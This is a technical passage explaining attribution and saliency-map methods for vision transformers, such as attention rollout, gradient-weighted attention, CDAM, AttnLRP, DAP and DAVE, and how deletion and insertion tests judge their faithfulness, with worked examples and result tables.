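A vector's length also doesn't capture its direction, so two patches would both look important even if their long vectors pointed in opposite directions and canceled in the sum. The measure describes what one attention step adds to a token, and later layers may use that addition for or against a class, or not at all.

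### Leaving out the early layers

Several methods replace the attention weights in rollout with better matrices of this kind. In *SkipPLUS*, Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) tested such methods, most of them designed for text, on three image classifiers, two for ImageNet classes and one for abnormalities in bone X-rays. The methods did worse than the best existing ones for vision transformers, which Mehri and colleagues attribute to how the tested methods combine layers.

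Multiplying small numbers layer after layer can shrink a saliency map's values almost to zero. ALTI, which sets negative entries to zero, produced nearly black maps on ViT-Base and did worse than a random ranking of the patches, although it did well on another model. In plain attention rollout, the values can't all shrink this way because each row always sums to one.

The early layers are the other cause. DecompX splits each token's vector into parts that come from the individual input tokens, and so needs no rollout. When it began at the first layer, its maps were noisy. Simply starting later improved them a lot, but the best starting layer is hard to know in advance. SkipPLUS avoids the choice by starting the method M at every layer from the middle onwards and adding the maps:

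$$
\text{SkipPLUS}=\sum_{\ell=m}^{L-1} M(f_\ell)(x_\ell),\qquad\quad m=\lceil L/2\rceil
$$

Here f_ℓ is the part of the network from layer ℓ to the end, x_ℓ contains the tokens that enter it, and layer numbering starts at zero. A variant called PLUS adds the maps from all layers.

Both variants improved the text-based methods and plain attention maps on tests of removing patches, adding them back and covering the object. DecompX with SkipPLUS performed best overall, except when adding patches for one of the ImageNet models. Mehri and colleagues chose the middle layer as a starting point after leaving out the early layers one by one and finding that starting from the first or the middle layer worked best.

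Adding the layers also has some basis in the architecture, because the class token's final vector is its starting vector plus whatever each layer added. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (Liao, Gao and Zhang, 2025) uses this to show how a map builds up. The method makes one map per layer from the class token's attention and the value vectors, weighted for one class, and adds the maps layer by layer. Such a sum counts what the class token took directly from each patch's token, but not what the patch's token had taken from other patches.

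In the two-layer example, adding the class token's attention weights from both layers gives each patch 0.8. Starting from the middle leaves only the second layer, where patch 2 again leads by 0.6 to 0.2. Leaving out early layers can therefore change which patch comes first. A map that starts in the middle shows which tokens mattered from that depth onwards. Drawing it over the image assumes that each of those tokens still represents its own patch. The removal tests give this assumption some support, since Mehri and colleagues removed the patches from the input itself.

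### When every token gets the same map

Repeated averaging with positive weights can only pull the tokens together, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains. Rollout consists entirely of such averaging, so its rows tend to become alike as the network gets deeper. The Dobrushin coefficient measures how far they still differ:

$$
\kappa(R)=\tfrac12\,\max_{i,j}\sum_k\big|R_{ik}-R_{jk}\big|
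$$

The coefficient is 1 if at least one pair of rows has no overlap and 0 if all rows are identical. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, trained transformers of different depths to predict people's age from 72 blood and clinical measurements. The coefficient of the average rollout fell from 0.17 with 3 layers to 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20. The predictions were about equally good at every depth, so the similarity of the rows did not indicate how well a model predicted age.

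Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, found the same in vision models. The rollout among patches, averaged over 512 images, had a coefficient of 0.093 for DINOv2's ViT-S, 0.075 for ViT-B and 0.0022 for ViT-L. Averaging over images lowers the coefficient, but Rola's upper bound for single images is also small for ViT-L, at 0.065 on average. ViT-L's patch features are good enough to segment images and estimate depth, so its patch tokens must differ, yet its rollout, taken literally, implies that they end up nearly the same. The differences must come from the parts that rollout leaves out or gets wrong, namely the values, the MLPs, the normalisation and the true weight of the residual connection.

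In a saliency map, the rollout row for a patch of sky can therefore be almost the same as the row for a patch on the dog. Rola removed the class token from these matrices, so the figures don't cover its row, but the same averaging applies to it. The row that all tokens share can be uneven. It was clearly less even in Biccari and colleagues' trained models than in untrained ones, so it reflects something learned. It shows which inputs get high weight from all tokens.

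In Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark, rollout was the most stable method, but its brightest point fell on the object hardly more often than chance. This may be because rollout's maps depend little on the details of the image, so they change little when the image changes.

Biccari and colleagues compared rollout's ranking of the 72 measurements with scores from a gradient-based explanation method. On average, half to three quarters of the top six measurements were the same for both methods, but the correlation across all 72 was close to zero. The researchers call rollout a diagnostic of how attention spreads, not a causal explanation.

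As *Protego* (2025) points out, rollout also gives the same map for every class, since no class score enters the product. This matters most when an image contains several objects. In Su and Luo's patch-removal test, rollout scored 0.269 on ImageNet but 0.148 on PASCAL VOC images with two classes, while their own class-specific method rose from 0.382 to 0.463. But in another removal test, *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* found that a small ViT with rollout did much better than three other model-method pairs when the removed parts were filled with black, though the order reversed when they were filled with a blur.

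A useful check on a rollout map is to plot the class token's row beside the rows of a few background patches, using the same colour range for all of them and no min-max scaling. If the rows look alike, the map shows a pattern common to all tokens and nothing specific to the class token.

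## Explaining the score of one class

Neither an attention map nor rollout can separate a cat from a dog in the same photograph, because each gives one map for all classes. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* compared several methods on pictures with two objects, and only Grad-CAM and the paper's own method gave different maps for the two labels.

A map for "cat" has to use the cat score, the number the classifier gives this class before it turns its scores into probabilities. In the last layer, one head gives the class token the sum of the values vⱼ, each multiplied by its attention weight aⱼ. If y is the class score and g is its gradient with respect to that sum, then

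$$
\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}=g\cdot v_j,\qquad\quad a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}=a_j\,(g\cdot v_j)
$$

The product on the right estimates how much patch j raises or lowers the score through this head. The table shows this product for two patches, using invented numbers.

| | Attention weight | Gradient for "cat" | Product for "cat" | Gradient for "dog" | Product for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
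| Cat patch | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Dog patch | 0.4 | −1 | −0.4 | 3 | 1.2 |

The attention weights are the same for both labels, but the products now highlight the right animal for each label. Most of the methods below build on this product.

### Attention multiplied by its gradient

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, compute the product for every entry of every attention matrix. They set negative products to zero, average the heads, add the identity matrix for the residual connection, and multiply through the layers:

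$$
\bar A_\ell=\operatorname{mean}_{\text{heads}}\big(\nabla A_\ell\odot A_\ell\big)^{+},\qquad\quad R=(I+\bar A_L)\cdots(I+\bar A_1)
$$

Here ∇A contains the derivatives of the class score with respect to the attention weights. As in rollout, the map is the class token's row of R without its first entry.

Setting negative products to zero before averaging the heads, rather than after, can make a patch look more important. If a patch has a product of 0.6 in one head and −0.5 in another, their average is 0.05. Setting the negative product to zero first gives an average of 0.3, so the patch looks six times as important.

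The values in R don't divide the class score among the patches. The gradient for an attention weight in an early layer already includes that weight's influence through later layers, so multiplying by the later matrices counts part of this influence again. Chefer and colleagues note that the gradients make the entries of Ā small. If the entries are around 0.01, a path through the attention of two layers contributes only about 0.0001, and the map is close to a sum of the class token's rows from each layer's Ā. This may prevent the blending that makes rollout's rows alike in deep models.

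*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* describes an earlier version of the method, which uses the attention weight's relevance in the product instead of the weight itself. This relevance is the share of the class score that relevance propagation passes back to the weight. Propagation through a matrix product would otherwise give each factor the full relevance and double the total, so the method rescales the two shares.

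Chefer and colleagues compared the versions on ViT-Base using ImageNet's validation images. They masked between 10 and 90 per cent of the pixels in the order given by each map and measured the area under the accuracy curve.

| Map for the predicted class | Most relevant pixels first (lower is better) | Least relevant pixels first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 23.99 | 45.55 |
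| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 |
| Gradient × relevance | 17.03 | 54.16 |
| Gradient × attention | 17.32 | 54.61 |

Each version wins one of the tests by less than half a point, which supports their conclusion that the relevance step is unnecessary.

The original tests provide less evidence about whether the maps can distinguish between two labels. In the relevance version, replacing the gradient with the attention weight lowered the overlap with object masks only from 61.95 to 59.88 per cent, still above rollout's 55.42. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so a map can score well without being specific to a class.

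PASCAL VOC images with two classes are more informative. On these images, the relevance version scored 0.403 in Su and Luo's patch-removal test, while rollout scored 0.148. The gradient therefore makes a large difference when the picture contains objects from different classes.

*Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (Jo, Jang and Park, 2026) reports a less favourable result for Chefer and colleagues' method. Jo, Jang and Park made one map for the predicted class and another for the class with the next-highest score, then computed the rank correlation ρ between them. Their class-sensitivity score is 0 for identical maps and 1 for exactly reversed ones. They print the formula as 1 − ρ/2, but rollout's score of zero fits (1 − ρ)/2. Chefer and colleagues' method scored 0.027 on ViT-B, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95. Such similar maps aren't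 necessarily a fault, since the two classes are often similar, and a model may use the same ears and fur to recognise two breeds of dog.

The method did worse than rollout on the larger ViT-L, which is harder to excuse. Removing the regions it ranked most relevant left more of the model's confidence than removing those rollout ranked highest (0.609 against 0.564, where lower is better), and adding them to an empty image restored less (0.632 against 0.694).

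In *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) introduce GradSkip, which replaces the equal weighting of heads with weights based on their gradients and how concentrated their attention is. Instead of using the fixed identity matrix, it estimates for each layer how much relevance should follow the residual connection. They report the best faithfulness among the methods they tested, with less than a fourteenth of the computation of the best existing ones. The estimate for the residual connection is still rough because it compares a block's output with its input. If that output includes the residual part, a block that changes nothing still gets half the relevance.

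### Stopping at the last attention layer

Class-discriminative attention maps (CDAM), from Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, use the tokens that enter the last attention layer. The method multiplies each entry of a token Tᵢ by the gradient of the class score with respect to that entry, and adds the results:

$$
S_i=\sum_m T_{im}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial T_{im}}
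$$

Brocki and colleagues take the tokens after layer normalisation, which they found worked far better than using them before it.

The formula doesn't mention attention, but the attention weight appears when one works out the gradient. From this point on, a patch token can affect the classifier only through the class token's attention, where it supplies a value vᵢ and, through its key, a raw score sᵢ. For one head without bias terms, the chain rule gives

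$$
S_i=a_i\Big[\,g\cdot v_i+s_i\;g\cdot(v_i-o)\Big],\qquad\quad o=\sum_k a_k v_k
$$

The weight aᵢ multiplies the bracket, so a patch that gets no attention has a CDAM score of zero. Two patches with the same bracket have scores proportional to their attention weights, but the bracket generally differs between patches and can be negative. With several heads, the score is the sum of this expression over the heads.

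The first term in the bracket gives the same product as before. The second describes how the class score would change if the patch drew more attention away from the others. Suppose g·vᵢ is 1, g·o is 2 and the raw score is 3. The bracket is then 1 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −2. The patch's own value raises the class score, but CDAM shows the patch as counter-evidence because attending to it takes attention away from patches that raise the score more.

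Brocki and colleagues mainly tested a classifier trained on top of a DINO model. They blurred pixels in the order given by each map, compared maps for different classes in photographs with several objects, and counted near-zero scores to see how compact the maps were. They report that CDAM and two averaged variants did better than seven other methods on all three tests. One variant averages 50 maps made with noise added to the tokens, and the other averages 50 maps made while scaling the tokens up from zero.

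CDAM also works without a classifier, which makes it useful for self-supervised models that have no class scores. One can average the class-token vectors of, for example, ten pictures of dogs, and replace the class score with the dot product between that average and the new image's class-token vector. The map then shows which patches make the image resemble the examples.

The main limitation is that CDAM explains only the classifier and the last block, as Brocki and colleagues acknowledge. Su and Luo criticise it for missing evidence from the middle layers. When they restricted their own method to the last layer, its faithfulness on PASCAL VOC fell from 0.463 to 0.350 and its overlap with the objects from 0.370 to 0.149. The restricted method's formula isn't identical to CDAM's, but the result suggests that much of the useful information is in earlier layers.

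### Sending the score back through every layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) carries relevance all the way back to the pixels. A linear layer with inputs x and weights w divides the relevance of its outputs among its inputs by the rule

$$
R_j=\sum_i\frac{x_j\,w_{ji}}{\sum_k x_k\,w_{ki}}\;R_i
$$

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is based on conservation, which means the relevances in every layer should add up to the class score. An input that supplied a quarter of a sum gets a quarter of that sum's relevance.

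Attention complicates this because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image and then applies softmax. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) proposed rules for these steps.

| Step in the model | What happens to its relevance |
|---|---|
| Linear layer | The inputs share it in proportion to their contributions |
| Activation function in the MLP | It passes through unchanged |
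| Rescaling in a normalisation layer | It passes through unchanged |
| Matrix product (weights with values, queries with keys) | Each factor gets half |
| Softmax | Raw score sᵢ gets sᵢ(Rᵢ − aᵢ ΣRₖ), where Rᵢ is the relevance of weight aᵢ |

The softmax rule multiplies each raw score by its gradient, as CDAM does in its second term. The rule does not conserve relevance. For the earlier raw scores of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.70, 0.26, 0.03 and 0.01. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the others have none, the raw scores get relevances of 1.21, −0.77, −0.03 and 0, which add up to 0.41 instead of 1.

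Conservation matters because it puts the relevances in the same units as the class score. If they add up to a score of 9, a patch with a relevance of 0.8 accounts for 0.8 points of that score, and one can compare that figure with those from another image. Without conservation, the values can at most rank the patches within one map. But conservation doesn't prove that a map is faithful, since giving every patch an equal share of the score would also satisfy it.

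A rule that conserves total relevance can still produce extreme values when contributions nearly cancel. If a residual connection adds 1,000 and −999, the sum is 1, and dividing a relevance of 1 in proportion to the inputs gives 1,000 to one and −999 to the other. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026), which uses AttnLRP's rules, also warns that relevance becomes unstable when the denominator is close to zero. Adding a small number to the denominator limits the problem but slightly changes the total relevance.

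Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on vision transformers and three language models (LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5), and reported that it was more faithful than the alternatives. Later results on images cast doubt on whether its maps divide up the score. In an ablation in *HiLRP* (2026), AttnLRP's softmax rule kept only 0.29 of the relevance. CP-LRP, an older method that treats the attention weights as constants and sends relevance only through the values, kept 0.82. *HiLRP* therefore uses the CP-LRP rule, even though AttnLRP's rule located objects better on ViT-B.

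Treating attention as constant is a sensible choice for explaining a score. But a patch can also affect the answer by changing where the class token attends, and a map that follows only the values doesn't show this.

### Dropping or keeping negative evidence

Chefer and colleagues discard negative products, as does Attention Guided CAM. This gives clean maps of one object, but a patch that counts against the class looks the same as one with no effect, since both have a value of zero.

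Su and Luo's method, BiCAM, keeps both positive and negative values in its maps. For a picture of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "tusker" is positive on the elephant and negative on the zebra, and the map for "zebra" has the opposite signs.

The negative maps matched the other objects in the picture less closely than the positive maps matched the named objects. Their intersection over union was 0.259 on PASCAL VOC and 0.114 on COCO, compared with 0.370 and 0.297 for the positive maps. The negative maps therefore contain some useful information about competing objects on VOC, but are a poor guide to them on COCO.

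Keeping the sign may also explain part of BiCAM's lead in the removal tests, because a signed map ranks patches that count against the class below neutral ones, while a clipped map gives both a score of zero. But Su and Luo's ablations varied only the layers and the temperature, not the clipping, so they don't show how much of the lead comes from the negative values.

Min-max scaling can easily spoil a signed map because it moves zero. If the values run from −3 to 1, zero becomes 0.75, and a threshold of 0.5 then marks every neutral patch as part of the object. Something similar may have happened in BiCAM's ImageNet test, which scaled and thresholded the signed map. Recall was 0.93, but precision was only 0.59. Marking the whole picture would give about the same precision if the boxes are as large as those in Nishankar and colleagues' images. A signed map needs a colour scale centred on zero,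 with the same range in both directions.

Su and Luo also propose using the ratio of positive to negative evidence to detect adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to mislead the model. The ratio rose under all three attacks they tried, and its change separated attacked from clean images with an average AUROC of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance. But measuring that change requires the same image from before the attack, which someone checking a suspicious image would not normally have.

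A negative value means that, according to the gradient, a very small change in that direction would lower the class score. It does not mean that removing the object would raise the score. The sign is worth keeping when explaining why the model preferred one class to another, but the positive part is enough for drawing a box around the named object.

### Decision-Aware Attention Propagation

Jo and colleagues' own method, Decision-Aware Attention Propagation (DAP), uses Grad-CAM to make rollout specific to a class. It first scales the Grad-CAM values of the patches from 0 to 1 and gives the class token a value of 1. These values, written d, then modify the attention matrix of every layer before the usual multiplication:

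$$
\hat T_{ij}=(A+I)_{ij}\,d_i\,d_j,\qquad\quad T_{ij}=\frac{\hat T_{ij}}{\sum_k \hat T_{ik}}=\frac{(A+I)_{ij}\,d_j}{\sum_k (A+I)_{ik}\,d_k}
$$

In effect, DAP multiplies each token's incoming weight by its Grad-CAM value at every layer. As the last expression shows, every entry in row i contains the factor dᵢ, so dividing by the row's sum cancels it unless it is zero. Multiplying by both dᵢ and dⱼ therefore doesn't favour connections in which both tokens matter to the class, although Jo and colleagues say it does.

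The test of DAP used 800 ImageNet training images, four from each of 200 classes. Deletion measures the model's confidence as the most relevant regions are removed, so a lower score is better. Insertion measures it as those regions are added back, so a higher score is better.

| Model | Method | Deletion | Insertion | Class sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | Rollout | 0.187 | 0.533 | 0.000 |
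| | Chefer and colleagues | 0.162 | 0.542 | 0.097 |
| | DAP | 0.200 | 0.510 | 0.386 |
| ViT-B | Rollout | 0.397 | 0.654 | 0.000 |
| | Chefer and colleagues | 0.309 | 0.703 | 0.027 |
| | DAP | 0.249 | 0.755 | 0.259 |
| ViT-L | Rollout | 0.564 | 0.694 | 0.000 |
| | Chefer and colleagues | 0.609 | 0.632 | 0.092 |
| | DAP | 0.398 | 0.798 | 0.355 |

DAP does best on the two larger models. On ViT-T, the smallest, its maps differ most between classes but do worse than rollout's on both deletion and insertion, so class sensitivity doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Jo and colleagues suggest that small models' attention is less reliable, though poor Grad-CAM values could also explain the result.

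GMAR, which uses gradients to weight whole heads, also had a class sensitivity of 0.000 on every model. Changing a head's weight brightens or dims all its patches together, which evidently does little to separate two labels.

DAP can't correct a serious mistake in the Grad-CAM map. A patch with a Grad-CAM value of zero receives no weight in any layer, so it is black in the final map no matter how much attention it got.

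### DAVE and the patch grid

The maps described so far have one value per patch, except AttnLRP's, which have one per pixel. Pixel-level maps of vision transformers often show a regular grid that follows the patch boundaries. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) attributes such artefacts to the patch embedding and the way attention routes information. Its method, Distribution-aware Attribution via ViT Gradient Decomposition, is meant to remove the grid without going back to one value per patch.

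The method writes each layer as a matrix that depends on the input, multiplied by that input, plus a constant. By the product rule, the layer's derivative has two parts:

$$
F(X)=L(X)\,X+B,\qquad\quad DF=\underbrace{L(X)}_{\text{effective transformation}}+\underbrace{\big(DL(X)\big)X}_{\text{change in the transformation}}
$$

For the function x² · x at x = 1, the full derivative is 3. Holding the factor x² constant gives 1, and the change in that factor adds the other 2. Wróbel and colleagues keep only the first part because they found that the second makes maps unstable. For attention, this means holding the attention weights constant, as the older LRP rule does.

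DAVE then rotates the image by a random angle of up to 20 degrees, adds a little noise, computes the effective transformation, and rotates the result back. It averages 50 such results and multiplies the average by the original pixels. The patch grid doesn't rotate with the image, so the grid lines fall in different places once the results are rotated back. They fade in the average, while the evidence on the object stays aligned.

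Wróbel and colleagues used two localisation tests. The first, the grid pointing game, normally places photographs of different classes side by side and measures how much of a class's map falls on the right photograph. They instead describe it as checking whether the brightest point falls on the object. Some of their scores are below 30 per cent, which fits the usual version better, since a random point would hit a typical ImageNet bounding box more often than that. The second test applies the attention-mass measure described earlier to the values of each map. "Gradient × relevance" is the earlier method of Chefer and colleagues.

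| Method | Grid, ViT-B | Grid, DeiT III-B | Grid, DINO-B | In box, ViT-B | In box, DeiT III-B | In box, DINO-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × relevance | 55.0 | 52.3 | 50.0 | 80.8 | 81.9 | 81.6 |
| AttnLRP | 58.4 | 53.8 | 37.5 | 60.8 | 77.7 | 76.0 |
| DAVE | 60.2 | 65.8 | 51.3 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 83.4 |

DAVE's clearest gain is 12 points on the grid test with DeiT III. It leads that test by less than two points with the other two models in the table, and on ViT-B the 2021 method puts more of its map inside the box. AttnLRP does well on the ViT-B grid test but puts only 60.8 per cent of its map inside the box. A map spread evenly over the image would score almost as much, 59 per cent, on boxes like those in Nishankar and colleagues' images. A method can evidently be good at distinguishing between objects and still put much of its map on the background.

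DAVE also preserved the class probability best on ViT-B and DeiT III in a pixel-removal test. The test removed pixels only in order from least to most relevant, so it measures how well a map identifies pixels the model doesn't need. It doesn't directly test the map's brightest pixels.

Wróbel and colleagues also show that DAVE's maps stay consistent when the image is rotated by 5 degrees and shifted slightly, while AttnLRP's change. DAVE averages over rotations of up to 20 degrees, so some of this stability is by design. Averaging makes the map easier to read, but if the model itself reacts strongly to a small rotation, the average will hide that.

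### Cost, access and visible faults

All of these methods need access to the model's internal values and gradients, so they can't explain a model available only through a service that returns its answers. The table's entries are for one image and one class.

| Method | Computation | Changes to the code | Fault to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × attention | One forward and one backward pass | Hooks that record the attention weights and their gradients | Nearly the same map for two different objects |
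| CDAM | One forward pass, and a backward pass through the last block | Access to the tokens entering the last attention layer | Bright background patches inherited from the attention |
| AttnLRP | One forward and one modified backward pass | New backward rules for the layers | Grid lines and scattered pixels |
| BiCAM | One forward and one backward pass | Access to raw scores, values and gradients | Neutral background coloured as evidence after scaling |
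| DAP | One forward and one backward pass, plus rollout | Grad-CAM and all attention matrices | Black areas on the object where Grad-CAM was low |
| DAVE | About 50 modified forward and backward passes | Layers rewritten to hold their transformations constant | Traces of the grid if there are too few samples |

Gradient × attention is much easier to add to an existing model than the relevance version, which needs a custom implementation of every layer. BiCAM also ran 8.4 times faster than the relevance version in Su and Luo's test on ViT-B/16.

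Papers disagree about how much computation AttnLRP needs. *AttnLRP* puts it close to a single backward pass, and *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes a closely related form in one such pass by multiplying the input by a modified gradient. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) describes AttnLRP as computationally demanding, but compares it with methods that need no backward pass. The difference hardly matters for a single photograph, but it matters more in a system that has to produce a new map for every word it writes.

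Gradients can miss important features, a weakness that these tables don't show. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of 57 papers, point out that a gradient measures local sensitivity and can vanish when the model's response levels off. For example, if either of two features is enough for the model to recognise a cat, a small change to one may hardly affect the score, so both can look unimportant. It is safer to take the gradient of the class score than of the probability, because a probability near 1 barely changes even when the score does.

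A quick check for any of these methods is to draw the maps for "cat", "dog" and a class that isn't in the picture, all on the same colour scale. If the cat and dog maps look alike, the method has failed to separate the two classes. If the map for the absent class is equally strong, strong colours are weak evidence that an object is there.

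## Testing whether a map is faithful to the model

A method can give different maps for "cat" and "dog" and still highlight patches that hardly affect either score. To find out whether the highlighted patches matter, one has to change the image and run the model again.

### Removing patches in order

A perturbation test does this in four steps:

1. Rank the patches from the highest map value to the lowest.
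2. Remove them in that order, a few at a time, and record the model's probability for the class after each step.
3. Plot the probability against the share of patches removed, and take the area under the curve.
4. Repeat the procedure with the patches in random order, and compare the areas.

The deletion test removes the highest-ranked patches first and measures the area under the curve of the model's score. A faithful map gives a small area. Removing the lowest-ranked patches first should instead give a large one. The insertion test starts with an empty image and adds the highest-ranked patches first. If both tests fill the gaps in the same way, insertion produces the same images as removal from the bottom, in reverse order, so the two areas are equal.

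Suppose an image has five patches and the model gives "boat" a probability of 0.90. The empty image scores 0.10. To that, patch A adds 0.40, B adds 0.20, C and D add 0.10 each, and E, which is sky, adds nothing. One map ranks the patches correctly. Another puts the sky first, as an attention map might if the sky patch's token has a high norm, and ranks the rest correctly.

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
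|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct map (A, B, C, D, E) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Correct map, from the bottom | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Sky first (E, A, B, C, D) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Average of all random orders | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

One misplaced patch removes almost all of the map's advantage over random order. Without the last row, a reader couldn't tell whether 0.48 was a good score.

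Larger steps hide such mistakes. If the test removes two patches at a time, the sky disappears together with patch A, and the probability falls at the first step for both maps. The areas become 0.34 and 0.45, so the gap between the maps shrinks from 0.16 to 0.11.

In real images, the effects of patches on the score don't simply add up. If either of two patches is enough for the model to recognise the boat, deletion has no effect until both are gone, while inserting either one restores the full score. A map that marks only one of the two can therefore do well on insertion and badly on deletion.

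### What to put in the gaps

Removing a patch from an image requires replacing it with something else, such as black, grey or a blurred copy. Black squares may disrupt a model's predictions simply because its training data contained no such images. A blurred copy looks more natural but may leave the patch recognisable. Vision transformers also allow attention masking, which prevents all other tokens from attending to the patch.

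*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* compared four ways of removing patches, using a model that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. It used a test set of 116 scans and removed patches in steps of 5 per cent. The table shows deletion areas for some of the methods. Gradient rollout is rollout with gradient-weighted attention, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that multiplies activations and gradients entry by entry.

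| Order of removal | Black | Image's lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM beats random order by only 0.008, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. With attention masking, Grad-CAM beats random order by 0.176. The black value lay far outside the range of the scans. Chance level for three classes is about 0.33, so an area of 0.355 for random order suggests that a few black patches anywhere were enough to ruin the prediction, after which the order of removal hardly matters.

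The study therefore prefers attention masking, which leaves the remaining pixels unchanged. This is a good default for a ViT, but masking a patch also removes any other role its token had. If the token was an attention sink, losing the sink may change the prediction even if that part of the image was irrelevant.

The ranking of methods can also depend on which part of the deletion curve is scored. Grad-CAM and gradient rollout tie over the whole curve, but over the first 30 per cent gradient rollout does slightly better, scoring 0.110 to Grad-CAM's 0.117 (lower is better). The 95 per cent intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence of a real difference. The early steps are still worth reporting separately, because they test the brightest patches while most of the image is intact.

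### The same maps with a different fill

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* found that the fill had a larger effect in tests on semiconductor wafer maps, which are 64-by-64-pixel images showing which chips on a wafer failed. The models sort these images into nine classes of defect pattern. In the main test, which covered three training runs of each model, the ViT with rollout had a deletion area of 0.211, while Swin and two convolutional networks, all with Grad-CAM, had areas between 0.432 and 0.525. The ViT was also ahead in eight of the nine classes.

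The researchers then repeated the test with a blur on 198 wafer maps, using one training run of each model.

| Map and model | Filled with zero | Filled with a blur |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout on ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Grad-CAM on Swin-Tiny | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| Grad-CAM on ResNet18 with attention blocks | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 | 0.544 | 0.681 |

The ViT drops from a clear lead to third place when the fill changes from zero to blur. The paper calls it the worst under blur, but Swin's area is slightly larger. The paper argues that zero is the natural fill because it stands for the background outside the wafer, whereas a blur may preserve part of the defect. This is reasonable, although a hole in the middle of a wafer would also be an unusual input for the model. The results support the claim that rollout identified the pixels whose replacement by zero changed the answer,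 but not the broader claim that rollout explained the answer.

Deletion areas are also hard to compare between models, because they depend on how easily each model loses confidence as well as on the map. The study addressed this with RISE, which hides random parts of the image thousands of times and averages the masks, weighting each by the class probability the model gives with that mask applied. RISE uses only the model's outputs, so it works the same way for every model. With RISE maps, all four deletion areas fell between 0.091 and 0.130, so most of the earlier gap came from the maps rather than the models.

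RISE also did much better than rollout on the ViT, 0.093 against 0.221. This may be partly because RISE makes its map by replacing pixels with zeros, which is also how the test removes them. RISE needs 4,000 runs of the model for each image, and it isn't reliably better. On MVTec AD, a set of photographs of industrial products, it scored between 0.656 and 0.938 and did worse than Grad-CAM on the three models where Grad-CAM was used.

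### Who gets to know the class?

Grad-CAM can make a map specifically for "malignant", which gives it an advantage in a test that tracks the probability of "malignant". Attention maps and rollout don't depend on the class, so a direct comparison with Grad-CAM can't separate the quality of the map from the benefit of class information. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* therefore averaged each gradient-based method's maps over the three classes and tested both the class-specific and averaged maps with attention masking.

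| Order of removal | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.512 | 0.505 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.407 | 0.562 |
| Rollout | 0.413 | 0.565 |
| Grad-CAM, one class | 0.336 | 0.637 |
| Grad-CAM, averaged over classes | 0.475 | 0.528 |
| HiResCAM, one class | 0.417 | 0.583 |
| HiResCAM, averaged over classes | 0.421 | 0.568 |

Grad-CAM drops from the top to well below plain attention, while HiResCAM hardly changes. The study concludes that part of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from access to the class rather than from how they make a map. However, the averaged versions also use absolute gradients instead of discarding negative ones, so access to the class is not the only thing that changed.

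The model was right in only 57 per cent of the test cases. A faithful map should show what a model relies on however accurate the model is, so the low accuracy doesn't invalidate the comparison. But the ranking of the methods comes from one model and one medical task.

### Checking the sizes of the values

Deletion and insertion tests depend only on how the patches are ranked, so the raw-score map and the attention map of a single head get identical results. If people will interpret the colours as amounts, the test should depend on the amounts too.

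SaCo, a coefficient from 2024, goes some way towards this. It sorts the pixels into groups from the brightest to the darkest, replaces one group at a time, and records how much the class probability drops. It then compares every pair of groups:

$$
F=\frac{\sum_{i<j} c_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j)}{\sum_{i<j}(s_i-s_j)},\qquad\quad c_{ij}=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } d_i\ge d_j\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
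$$

Here s_i is the total map value of group i, and d_i is the drop in probability when that group alone is replaced. The groups are numbered from brightest to dimmest, so s_i − s_j is never negative. A pair counts in the map's favour if the brighter group has at least as large an effect, and against it otherwise. F runs from −1 to 1.

Consider two maps of the five-patch image that both put the sky first, treating each patch as a group.

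| | E (sky) | A | B | C | D | Deletion area | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
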